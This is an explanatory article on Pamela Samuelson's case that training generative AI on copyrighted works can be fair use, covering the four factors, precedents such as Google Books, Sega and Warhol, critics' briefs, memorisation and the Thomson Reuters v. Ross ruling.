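# Pamela Samuelson's argument that training generative AI on copyrighted works can be fair use

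## Who Pamela Samuelson is, what she claims, and how fair use is judged

Pamela Samuelson is an American legal scholar who holds a chair in law and information at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2023 she has argued that developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code at a user's request) can sometimes train those systems on copyrighted works without a licence. Her argument rests on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work.

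Samuelson claims that training generative AI on copyrighted works can be fair use, not that it always is. In a keynote at the University of Colorado in November 2025, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she granted that the copyright owners "have a point", because developers copied millions of books for commercial ends without paying the people whose works they used. She did not think there was "a simple case either way". She also objected to treating all training alike. In her view, visual artists face more risk of market harm than programmers who posted their source code online for free, and nonprofit researchers have a better fair use argument than companies do. In a Stanford talk, announced in Stanford HAI's *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?*, she planned to explain why judges may find the developers' favourite precedents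 less helpful than the developers hope.

Some of Samuelson's best-known points are predictions of what a defendant would argue, and they are easy to mistake for her own position. In 2023 she described at length the arguments that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was likely to make. She gave her own view briefly, saying the company seemed to have a reasonable chance of winning. At Colorado she explained the plaintiffs' theory and then the defendants' without fully adopting either.

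Blake Reid, the law professor who introduced that keynote, said her work on copyright and technology goes back to the 1970s and includes software copyright and the liability of internet providers. In July 2023 the journal Science published her article "Generative AI meets copyright", which led to a podcast by Patja, Rozenshtein and Samuelson (2023), *Pam Samuelson on Copyright's Threat to Generative AI*. She has since followed the lawsuits in columns for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

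She has also filed briefs in the litigation. One supported GitHub, whose coding assistant Copilot draws on a model trained on open-source programs, and she discussed it in a podcast interview (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). She and colleagues filed another in a dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, arguing that the case summaries on which Ross trained its tool have very thin copyright protection, if any. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported in November 2026 that she and the law professor Christopher Jon Sprigman had filed a brief supporting neither party in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the largest group of cases. The judge had accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs and had not yet ruled on fair use.

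### What copyright covers

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights in their original works, and the most important one for training is the right to reproduce the work in copies. The law protects only the expression that the author contributed, such as the sequence of words in a poem or the melody of a song. Anyone may use ideas, facts, methods, styles, the stock elements of a genre, and wording for an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. For example, a photographer who takes a picture of a cat gains no rights over how cats' noses look. Samuelson adds that copyright does not cover what a reader infers from a body of work, such as how works of that kind are constructed.

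Much of her argument depends on that last point, because she thinks a model mostly takes unprotected material of this sort. But a developer cannot get at that material in a book without first copying the protected expression around it, which the law forbids unless the copying is fair use.

When Rozenshtein suggested that copyright exists to give creators an economic incentive, Samuelson answered that the Supreme Court has repeatedly named the public as the primary beneficiary. The Constitution lets Congress pass copyright laws to promote the progress of science, in the old sense of knowledge. She would therefore have courts ask whether allowing a use benefits the public overall, though she accepts that a use that ruins the market for a work is a problem under any view of copyright's purpose.

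### The four factors

The modern reading of the factors dates from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded and sold a parody of a Roy Orbison song without permission. The Court held that a commercial parody could qualify as fair use, and its reasoning shows how each factor works.

**Purpose.** Courts favour research, teaching, criticism and news reporting over commercial uses. Since *Campbell* they have also asked whether the use is transformative, which the Court defined as adding something new, with a different purpose or character, and "altering the first with new expression, meaning, or message". The parody in that case qualified because it commented critically on the original song. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character counts against it. The Court narrowed this test in *Warhol* (2023), and a new meaning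 or message alone is no longer enough. AI developers say that training has a different purpose from the novelist's, because they copy a novel to analyse it as data and the novelist wrote it to be read. The plaintiffs reply that a developer who copies a whole book, perhaps several times, has transformed nothing.

**Nature of the work.** Highly expressive works get stronger protection than factual or functional ones, such as instruction manuals and computer programs. Orbison's song was plainly expressive, but this didn't help the Court much, since people generally parody expressive works. Samuelson writes in *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* (2025) that this factor rarely plays a significant role. The factor weighed against the developers in the first two rulings on generative AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, because both companies had chosen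 books for their expressive quality.

Courts consider how much of a work was copied. Copying all of it usually weighs against fair use, but if the purpose is transformative, courts ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for that purpose. A parodist, for example, has to copy enough of a song for listeners to recognise it. An AI developer copies entire works, so it has to show that training requires this.

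**Market effect.** The main concern is market substitution, where people use the new work in place of the original. Someone who wants to hear Orbison will not buy 2 Live Crew's version instead. The Court distinguished substitution from other losses. If a parody is so cutting that people stop wanting the original, copyright offers no remedy, because the parody has not taken the original's place. One of the main disputes about training is now how far that distinction protects AI developers.

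Judges are supposed to weigh all four factors together, but Samuelson holds that in practice the first and the last decide most cases. She told RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024) that a finding of transformative use tends to have "a kind of spillover effect" on the other factors, while the market effect has usually decided the outcome. A use with a different purpose tends to serve a different demand, so it takes fewer sales from the original. This link is only a tendency, since the Supreme Court has held that recording a television programme at home to watch later is fair use, although nobody would call that transformative. With the parody, purpose and market effect support the same conclusion. With a model trained on novels, they could support opposite conclusions, because the copying serves a purpose remote from reading while the finished product may still compete for readers.

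### What training copies

In the 2023 Science article, Samuelson describes training as a process that starts with the developer breaking each work into tokens, small units such as words or parts of words. The model then learns statistical relations among them, such as which tokens tend to follow or appear near others, how often, and in what contexts. A language model typically does this by repeatedly predicting the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after each round of errors. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with descriptions, so that representations of cats end up close to each other. On her account, training produces a very large set of parameters that represent concepts found in the training data, and the pictures and texts are not stored as such.

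In 2023 Samuelson called the allegation that Stable Diffusion contains copies of its training images factually and technically inaccurate. She was more careful a year later in Samuelson (2024), *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, where she wrote that models do not "generally" contain recognisable expression from the works, and that a determined user can sometimes extract material that a model has memorised. The later version is easier to defend because a model can memorise a work that appears many times in its training data closely enough to reproduce it. She had given Mickey Mouse as an example of this in 2023.

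A developer makes copies of works while building a model, whatever the finished model contains. Samuelson says this happens when someone collects the works into a dataset and again during training. Each of these training copies is on its face an infringement of the reproduction right, and the developer is liable unless fair use or another defence applies. The lawsuits therefore concentrate on the training copies, since a plaintiff who challenges them does not have to show that the model ever produced anything resembling the plaintiff's work.

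The copying may involve more than one party. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The dataset contains links to images rather than the image files, and its largest version pairs 5.85 billion links with text descriptions. A developer who trains on it still has to download the images. Some developers also keep what they collect. In *Bartz*, the judge accepted Anthropic's training as fair use but ruled against the company on its stored library of pirated books.

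### The stakes

When Samuelson wrote about remedies in February 2024, copyright owners had brought 16 suits against generative AI developers in the United States. By her Colorado talk in November 2025 there were 59, up from 56 three days earlier. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 139 suits against AI companies as of 31 August 2026, and Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reported eight new ones that month.

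The sums at issue are large because US law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages, which they can collect without proving actual loss. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The statute requires only that an award be "just", and either side can insist that a jury set the amount. For a million eligible works, the minimum comes to $750 million and the maximum to $150 billion. Reid, opening the Colorado conference, put the potential total across the cases at hundreds of billions of dollars.

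Eligibility rules reduce that somewhat, because owners qualify only if they registered their works with the Copyright Office before the infringement began. Samuelson expected most class-action plaintiffs to fail this requirement. She also thought enormous awards would be hard to justify when the copies came mostly from the open internet and the actual damage might be tiny or zero. Still, she wrote that the claims could bankrupt most generative AI companies, except perhaps Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

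Removing copyright notices and similar information from works carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The programmers suing GitHub claimed more than $9 billion at the minimum rate by assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output, with three violations per output. Samuelson doubted that such claims would succeed, because removing a notice is a violation only if it helps to bring about or conceal an infringement.

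Courts may go beyond awarding money and order the destruction of infringing copies and of materials that a defendant used to make them. Four of the 16 early complaints asked for the destruction of models. The New York Times made the broadest request, asking for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. Samuelson takes the threat seriously, and said at Colorado that copyright is the only existing law that could force the generative AI industry "to its knees".

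She also sees several obstacles to such an order. The dataset and the model are distinct, so a court could find that the training copies infringed and the model did not. As of 2024, courts had declined to hold a later product unlawful merely because an infringing copy was used to make it. The developer of an openly released model like Stable Diffusion could destroy its own copies but not those already in circulation. A judge who finds infringement also has discretion to refuse to order destruction because of the lawful material in the training data, the money invested in the model or the effect on the public.

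There is little evidence yet of how judges will use that discretion. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee denied music publishers a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained Anthropic before trial, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. The denial suggests some caution about drastic orders, but because it came before trial, it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a developer that had lost.

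## Her case from the book-scanning and reverse-engineering precedents

A developer needs a legal excuse for every training copy, so Samuelson turns to cases in which courts excused copying whole works for purposes other than reading them. She builds a three-step argument from these cases. First, copyright does not protect the facts and statistical correlations that a model takes from the works. Second, the developer's purpose differs from the authors' purpose in publishing them. Third, the developer cannot achieve its purpose without copying whole works. Samuelson asserts the first step herself. She presents the other two mostly as what a defendant such as Stability AI would argue, though she agrees that courts have found similar digital uses fair.

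### Copying to reach unprotected material

The first step rests on Samuelson's account of training as the extraction of statistical relations among tokens. In *Generative AI Meets Copyright Law*, a lecture to Berkeley computing students, Samuelson (2023) said that for developers documents are "bags of words". In computing, a bag of words is a text reduced to its words and their counts, without their order. The phrase understates what a language model learns, because predicting the next token depends on word order, which is much of what copyright protects in a poem or a novel. Her description of training as extracting statistical relations is easier to defend, since no author owns the fact that one word often follows another across thousands of books.

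The main precedent for this step is *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Brauneis (2024) sets out the facts in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*. Accolade, an independent developer, wanted its games to run on Sega's console. To learn how a game cartridge communicates with the console, it copied the code of three Sega games and converted it into a form that programmers can read. The court held that this was fair use because Accolade had copied the code to find the commands that passed between cartridge and console. Those commands were functional, so copyright did not protect them.

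Samuelson also notes that the court did not object to Accolade's games competing with Sega's, because it thought copyright should encourage competition among works that do not infringe. An AI developer accused of copying in order to compete could make the same argument.

Samuelson reads the *Sega* decision as implying that Accolade might have lost if it had copied the code to take Sega's expression. The case therefore helps an AI developer only if the purpose of training is to extract unprotected material. If a model's outputs reproduced protected expression, the case could count against the developer.

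### A different purpose, and the need for whole copies

Samuelson relies mainly on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called Google Books, for the second step. Google had digitised millions of books from research libraries, indexed their contents and shown users a few snippets in answer to searches. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, called this "highly transformative" and held that it was fair use. Google had a commercial motive, but its purpose was very different from publishers' purpose in selling books, and the public got information it could not otherwise have had.

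Samuelson also points out that the scans allowed text and data mining, which is the computer analysis of large bodies of text. In her Berkeley lecture, she said the court had approved "other computational uses" along with search and snippets. Of the uses in Google Books, text and data mining is the closest to AI training. A researcher who counts words across a million books learns something about language and may never look for any one of those books.

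The same decision supports the third step. The court recognised that Google had to copy whole books to index them and show relevant snippets, and Samuelson predicted that Stability AI would make the same argument about images. Necessity is somewhat harder to show for training. Nobody can find a book through Google's search if Google leaves it out, whereas a developer needs a great many whole works but could probably omit any particular novel without making the model much worse. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* nevertheless accepted that copying entire books was reasonable for training.

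A year before Google Books, the same appeals court decided *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, about a digital library of millions of scanned books. Users could search the collection to find every book that mentioned a person or event, and the court held that this use was highly transformative. The library also gave people with print disabilities access to the full books. The court did not consider that use transformative but still held that it was fair.

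Samuelson has relied on *HathiTrust* less than others have. Her 2023 lecture and writing used Google Books but not *HathiTrust*. Her slides for the Colorado keynote, *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), described both parts of the *HathiTrust* ruling and compared training to "the Google Books cases" in the plural. She based that comparison on the search ruling and drew no conclusions about training from the ruling on print-disabled readers. She skipped most of this material in the talk for lack of time. Charlesworth (2025), a critic of the fair use defence and a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, names *HathiTrust*, Google Books and *Sega* as the decisions its supporters most notably rely on. Meta cited *HathiTrust* in *Kadrey*.

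In *Field v. Google*, a trial court held that it was transformative fair use for Google to copy material from Field's website to index it and store cached copies. Samuelson uses the case partly because Field had put his work on the open internet, as had the artists whose pictures trained Stable Diffusion. She thinks this could offset the strong protection that visual art normally gets under the second fair use factor. But the point does not apply to books on pirate sites because, as she notes, their authors did not post them there.

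In her Berkeley lecture, Samuelson added *A.V. v. iParadigms*, in which an appeals court held that a plagiarism checker's storage of students' papers was fair use. The company kept whole papers, but it used them for comparison with other papers and did not exploit their expression.

### Copies for people to enjoy

In the Colorado keynote that Silicon Flatirons transcribed, Samuelson compared generative AI with earlier technologies that copyright owners had fought. Photocopiers, home taping and file-sharing networks gave ordinary people what she calls consumptive copies, which are copies of whole works that they can read, watch or listen to as often as they like. She said training is more like Google Books, because the developer analyses relationships among words and images and the use is "non-expressive".

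The law professor Matthew Sag coined the term "non-expressive use" in 2009 for copying a work to analyse it as data, without delivering its expression to a reader or viewer. Samuelson illustrates the distinction with *Hachette v. Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned whole books, much as Google had, but it lent the digital copies to readers and lost its fair use defence. The two projects differed in how much of each book reached the public.

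The distinction alone does not decide cases. In the 1970s a court voted four to three to excuse librarians at the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, who had photocopied journal articles for researchers. The Supreme Court split four to four, which left the ruling in place. Those copies were consumptive, meaning people read them, as were the copies that the *HathiTrust* ruling allowed for print-disabled readers. A non-expressive purpose makes a defendant's case easier, but fair use does not require one, and Samuelson does not think it is enough. In *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, a law review article that traces these disputes, she expects the AI cases to depend on market effects.

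Other defenders of training are less guarded. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) told the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases that training was "profoundly transformative". He dismisses as vague the claim that language models absorb the expressive value of works, and says courts should judge the matter by what the models produce under realistic conditions. He notes that the US Justice Department has made a similar argument without using his term.

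Samuelson limits her comparison with Google Books to the use of works as training data. She treats the model's output as a separate question, and her critics object to that separation.

### Why critics think the precedents do not reach this far

In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright industries, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases. The Alliance accuses the defendants of trying to extract "categorical holdings where there are none" from earlier decisions, and argues that Google Books and the reverse-engineering cases are distinguishable. It also argues that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision significantly undermined the fair use rulings the defendants cite.

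An earlier brief filed against Meta in *Kadrey*, Copyright Alliance (2025), distinguishes Google's book scanning from Meta's AI training. Google helped readers to "identify and locate" books and designed its snippets so that they would not substitute for the originals. It also worked from legitimate copies, while the plaintiffs had evidence that Meta took books from pirate sites. Even so, the Second Circuit said that Google's case "tests the boundaries of fair use". The Alliance argues that if Google was near the limit, a company whose product writes new text for readers is beyond it.

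Atkinson, Barnett, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors*, also supported the authors against Meta. The ten signatories proposed a test for whether a technology exploits expression. If the books Google scanned or the papers iParadigms stored had been random groups of letters, the search engine and the plagiarism checker would have worked exactly as before. A language model trained on such material would be useless, and developers filter it out. The professors conclude that developers want the works for their expressiveness, which was irrelevant in the earlier cases.

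This is a better objection than the one about pointing readers to books. A court approved a plagiarism checker even though it does not help students find buyers for their essays, so directing people to the original cannot be a general requirement. The professors argue more broadly that Google's search and the plagiarism checker both gave users information about particular works. That fits the cases better, although it leaves out the computational research that Google's scans made possible. The thought experiment shows that a model's value depends on good writing, but writing is good partly because of its style and construction, which copyright does not protect.

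It matters most in New York how much the Google Books decision depended on the service pointing readers to books. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Judge Stein's ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit. He has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions in Google Books and *HathiTrust*, but not *Sega*, which comes from a different circuit.

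The critics also reject the idea that training is a purpose in its own right. The Copyright Alliance argues that courts look at what the copying is ultimately for. When a search engine shrank photographs into thumbnails, the court considered the purpose of showing the thumbnails in search results, not just the shrinking. A company that photocopied journal articles could not excuse the copying by calling it research. On this reasoning, a court should ask what the developer wants the model to do, and a generative model produces text and images of the same kinds as those it trained on.

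Samuelson stated much of this objection herself in her 2023 lecture. She noted that Google had made works easier to find and had not produced outputs that competed with them, while Stable Diffusion makes it easy to produce competing images. She could answer with *Sega*, where the copying led directly to rival games.

The professors think *Sega* is much narrower than that. The court rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copying infringes only if the final product is substantially similar to the original. It excused the copying because Accolade needed functional information, which it then used in games whose creative content came from its own staff. The professors write that Meta, by contrast, "provides none of the expressiveness the model depends on". The Copyright Alliance adds that the *Sega* court expressly gave software less protection than traditional literary works.

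In February 2025 the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* distinguished *Sega* on similar grounds. He said the reverse-engineering cases concerned computer code, whose underlying ideas a competitor could reach only by copying, and that Ross did not need to copy written case summaries to reach the ideas in them. The Third Circuit also ruled against Ross's fair use defence in September 2026, but it distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI.

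Samuelson relies on a narrower rule than the one the *Sega* court rejected, since hers requires that the copying be done to reach unprotected material. Critics therefore have to explain why copying to reach the patterns in prose should be harder to justify than copying to reach the interface in a game. One fair reason is that copyright gives code thinner protection than prose. Their argument from necessity is less convincing for generative AI, because although a person can read a novel without copying it, software cannot analyse one without making some copy.

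### What counts as expression

Brauneis, who also signed the professors' brief, attacks the idea of non-expressive use more directly. He argues that its supporters switch between three meanings of "expression", which he calls constitutive, actionable and felt. Constitutive expression is an author's individual creative choices, such as George Saunders's decision to have the fox who narrates *Fox 8* misspell "chickens". Actionable expression is a combination of choices large enough that copying it would infringe. Felt expression is the pleasure or other reaction that a person has to a work.

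| Meaning of expression | When a developer trains a model | When a person learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive: individual creative choices | The model learns from them | The person learns from them |
| Actionable: enough choices to infringe if copied | The output rarely contains it | The person's own work rarely contains it |
| Felt: a reaction to the work | Nobody has one | The reader has one |

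The only difference between the machine and the human learner is that the human feels a work's expression. Brauneis argues that this should make no legal difference, because copyright protects works for their power to educate as well as to entertain. Human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from, even when nothing they write resembles those works. He sees no reason to exempt a company from paying because its computer learned from books without feeling their expression.

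Samuelson and the professors draw different points from *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping does not cover the bookkeeping method it describes. Samuelson quoted the decision in her Berkeley lecture to show that readers must be free to use the knowledge in a book. The professors agree but point out that someone who makes an unauthorised copy of the textbook to learn bookkeeping still infringes. Both readings are sound, because *Baker* lets people use the method once they have learned it but does not establish a right to copy the book to learn it.

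Samuelson's first step, that a model learns only unprotected material, cannot by itself excuse the copying, because the same reasoning would excuse a student who learns from a pirated textbook. She also needs to argue that the student reads the pirated copy instead of buying the book, whereas nobody reads a training copy. Google Books supports treating that difference as important, but it concerned a search tool that did not write books. The case therefore leaves open whether the difference still matters when the copying produces a machine that writes them.

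### Samuelson's caution

Samuelson planned to question the developers' reliance on these precedents in a talk that Stanford HAI scheduled for November 2024. A year later, at Colorado, an audience member who teaches the cases raised the main difficulty with relying on them. He said the Google Books ruling had rested largely on the fact that the service directed searchers back to books they could buy, and asked why that was no longer part of the analysis for generative AI. He also wondered whether it suggested a policy other than licensing works from huge numbers of authors.

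Samuelson did not answer the question about pointing. She instead objected to treating all training alike, citing visual artists, programmers and the case summaries in *Ross* as examples.

Her reply suggests that the precedents fit some kinds of training better than others. In her 2023 lecture, she had similarly suggested that courts might be more receptive to a fair use defence for models trained on open-source software, because code is functional. She also thought language models might be less vulnerable than image generators, because they represent their training data more abstractly.

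Brauneis also allows for some variation. He imagines a company that trains a computer vision system on 50,000 travel photographs that happen to include stop signs. He thinks the company would have a reasonably strong claim to transformative use, since the photographers had no such purpose in mind and lose no market they had contemplated. If another company had taken the photographs specifically to train such systems, he would reject the fair use defence.

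## How infringing outputs and the Warhol decision affect her argument

Samuelson's comparison with book scanning covers only the training copies. She asks separately whether a model's outputs infringe, because that question calls for a different test. A developer who trains on a picture copies all of it, so the dispute is about fair use. An output may contain nothing that belongs to any particular artist, in which case it doesn't infringe and needs no fair use defense. To prove that an output infringes, an artist has to show that it is substantially similar to the protected expression in a specific earlier work.

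### When an output infringes

The artists who sued Stability AI tried to avoid that requirement. In their complaint, they called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" and alleged that every image it produces infringes because it derives from the training pictures. Copyright owners have an exclusive right to prepare derivative works, such as translations and film versions. Samuelson replied in her 2023 Science article that a work based on an earlier one infringes this right only if it takes a substantial amount of the original expression. She expected the claim to fail unless a court overturned decades of precedent.

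Early rulings support her argument. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that in 2024 a California court dismissed a claim that every output of OpenAI's models was an infringing derivative work. Courts in the Stability AI and Meta cases also dismissed claims that the model itself was an infringing derivative work.

Samuelson applies the same test when a user asks for an image "in the style of" a named artist. Copyright does not protect style, so the artist would have to show that the output closely resembles the expressive elements of a particular picture. An artist could therefore lose commissions to such images and still have no infringement claim based on them.

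She thought close matches would be rare because an image generator builds each new image from abstract representations of what its training pictures show. The model forms these representations during training, when the software adds noise to the pictures. She gave Mickey Mouse as an exception, because if the same character appears in many training images, a prompt could produce an infringing copy, especially if the developer had not removed duplicates or filtered the outputs. She added that a larger and more diverse dataset makes infringing outputs less likely. That seems right if the additional pictures show different things, but a larger dataset may also contain more pictures of Mickey.

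Samuelson wrote that in the Mickey Mouse case, the user may be the infringer rather than the developer. This makes sense if the user asks for Mickey by name. It is less convincing if the user asks for a cartoon mouse and gets Mickey, or if the developer skipped the precautions she describes. Samuelson said only that the user "may" be liable, so her view allows for claims against developers.

Samuelson also gives the example of a plaintiff who feeds in their own work to provoke a copy. This test can show that a model can reproduce the work, but it is weak evidence of what other users receive, since the plaintiff supplied some of the expression.

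Infringing outputs bear on whether training is fair use because they are evidence of why the developer copied the works. Samuelson wrote in Science that they "might tip the scale" against Stability AI's fair use defence. She relied on *Sega*, which excused copying to reach unprotected material. If a model regularly reproduces protected expression for its users, the developer can hardly say that it copied the works only for the patterns in them. Samuelson did not say how many infringing outputs would defeat the defence.

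### Whether the model contains copies

Samuelson also wrote in her 2023 article that Stable Diffusion does not contain its training images. This is almost certainly true for the great majority of images. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, quote a 2022 remark by Emad Mostaque, the former chief executive of Stability AI, that the company had squeezed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, far too little to store a picture.

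However, a model does not divide this space evenly. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. Samuelson's statement was therefore too strong as a claim about every image. Her 2024 wording, that models do not "generally" contain recognisable expression, is consistent with this evidence.

The evidence from language models is also stronger than it was in 2023. Researchers have extracted passages from some copyrighted works word for word. They have also found that even when they cannot extract an exact copy, a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim one, which can still infringe. Computer scientists attribute such copies to memorisation, which means that a work has left a strong enough imprint on the model's parameters for someone to reproduce part or all of it. Even a model's developers usually cannot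 say where in the parameters a given work is.

Lemley and Cooper explain why it matters whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it in the legal sense. If it does, the developer infringed by creating the model, unless fair use excuses that copy too. So did anyone who duplicated the model, for example by downloading an openly released one to a company server. This would be true even if nobody ever prompted the model for the work. If the model only holds information from which it can assemble a copy on request, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

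In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) thought a model could count as a copy of a work only if its probability of reproducing the work was at least high enough to rule out coincidence, not merely above zero. Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only when someone can extract the work without much difficulty. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

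No US court has decided the question, and two European courts have reached different results. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics. An English court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, as Samuelson's 2023 account would suggest. The cases involved different models and different laws, so both findings could be correct on their facts.

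If US courts adopt the functional test, Samuelson's argument would mostly survive, since few authors could show that their works are easy to extract. But where a work is easy to extract, the developer would have made the copy in the model, and could not defeat the claim by blaming the user for the output. It would also be harder to argue that a court should take no action against the model because only the dataset infringed.

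### What the Supreme Court decided in Warhol

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* raises a different problem for the training defence, because it made the purpose of a use more important. Samuelson (2024) recounts the facts in *Did the Solicitor General Hijack the Warhol v. Goldsmith Case?*. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984, Vanity Fair paid $400 to use the photograph once as an artist's reference and commissioned Andy Warhol to make a picture from it. He made sixteen, and the magazine published one with a credit to Goldsmith.

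After Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, put a different picture from the series on the cover of a commemorative issue. It paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000, and Goldsmith received neither payment nor credit. When she complained, the Foundation sued to have Warhol's works declared lawful. The trial court found fair use, but the Second Circuit reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with Goldsmith.

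The Court held that the 2016 licence was not a transformative use of the photograph. Both works were images of Prince that magazines could buy to accompany stories about him, so their purposes were the same or at least overlapped. Many people had read *Campbell* to mean that a new meaning or message could make a use transformative by itself. After *Warhol*, that is not enough, and courts pay more attention to whether the new use has a different purpose and how commercial it is.

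Samuelson sees two differences between *Warhol* and AI training. Warhol's print and Goldsmith's photograph were substantially similar in expression, and they competed in the same licensing market. She expected Stability AI to answer *Warhol* by showing that its outputs do not resemble the plaintiffs' pictures, and by arguing that the purpose of training is very different from artists' purpose in publishing their work. Infringing outputs would weaken the point about similarity, which is another reason they would damage a training defence.

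### How the Solicitor General changed the case

Samuelson also argues that *Warhol* decided much less than people often assume. The two sides had fought for six years over whether Warhol was entitled to create the pictures in 1984. The Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Supreme Court, then argued in a brief that only the 2016 licence was at issue. On this theory, each later use of a work needs its own justification, even if the artist created the work lawfully.

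In *What's Wrong and What's Missing in the SG's Amicus Brief* (2022), Samuelson and Gergen objected that this was not the question the Court had agreed to hear. They also thought that Warhol's works had to be either fair uses or infringing derivatives, with "no middle ground". They expected that the brief was unlikely to persuade the justices, but the Court ruled on the licence alone and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had lawfully created the works. The Court explained in a footnote that Goldsmith had abandoned her other claims.

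Samuelson concludes that the Warhol holding covers only the 2016 licence. She regards the rest of the opinion as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. That is a fair reading of what the Court formally decided, but trial judges tend to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning as well as its holdings, so a developer cannot safely dismiss the rest of the opinion. Samuelson also complains that the justices said almost nothing to clarify the line between transformative fair uses and infringing derivative works.

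The Copyright Alliance reads *Warhol* much more broadly, claiming that it undermined the older fair use rulings. That claim is most persuasive for rulings that relied on a new meaning or message. The Google Books ruling relied mainly on a difference in purpose, which *Warhol* still allows. *Warhol* better supports the critics' argument that courts should look beyond the copying to the finished product, since a model trained on novels can also write stories. If a court considers only what the developer does with the copies, the developer's purpose looks quite different from the novelists'.

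### A competing purpose in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, had to choose between those descriptions in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). The case concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that appear above judicial opinions on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves recounted that Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

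The ruling covers 2,243 of those headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them with the memos and the underlying opinions and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the contractor had copied them. According to Sag (2025), he had earlier declined, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, to decide fair use without a trial. In February 2025 he ruled against Ross, and the Third Circuit affirmed that decision on 29 September 2026.

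Samuelson and her colleagues argued in their brief that the headnotes have very thin copyright protection, if any, but the appeals court held that they are original enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying the merger doctrine, the rule that copyright does not cover wording for an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The thinness argument had a small effect on the fair use analysis, where the court thought the second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were largely factual.

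The rest of the fair use analysis went against Ross, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross pointed out that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to users, and the court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". The court also found harm in Westlaw's own market, because Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

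The court also distinguished the precedents Samuelson relies on. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. *Sega* and similar cases excused copying that was necessary to reach unprotected functional material. Ross could have written its questions from ten million judicial opinions that anyone may copy, but it used the headnotes because they made the work easier.

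*Ross* is a serious problem for the argument that non-infringing outputs protect a developer. Ross's question to the court, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World records it, described a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", but Ross still lost. Samuelson reads *Sega* to mean that copyright should welcome competition from works that do not infringe. That reading did not help Ross, which had copied without needing to and then competed with the same kind of product. After *Ross*, a developer in the Third Circuit needs to show a different purpose or a real need to copy, as well as non-infringing outputs.

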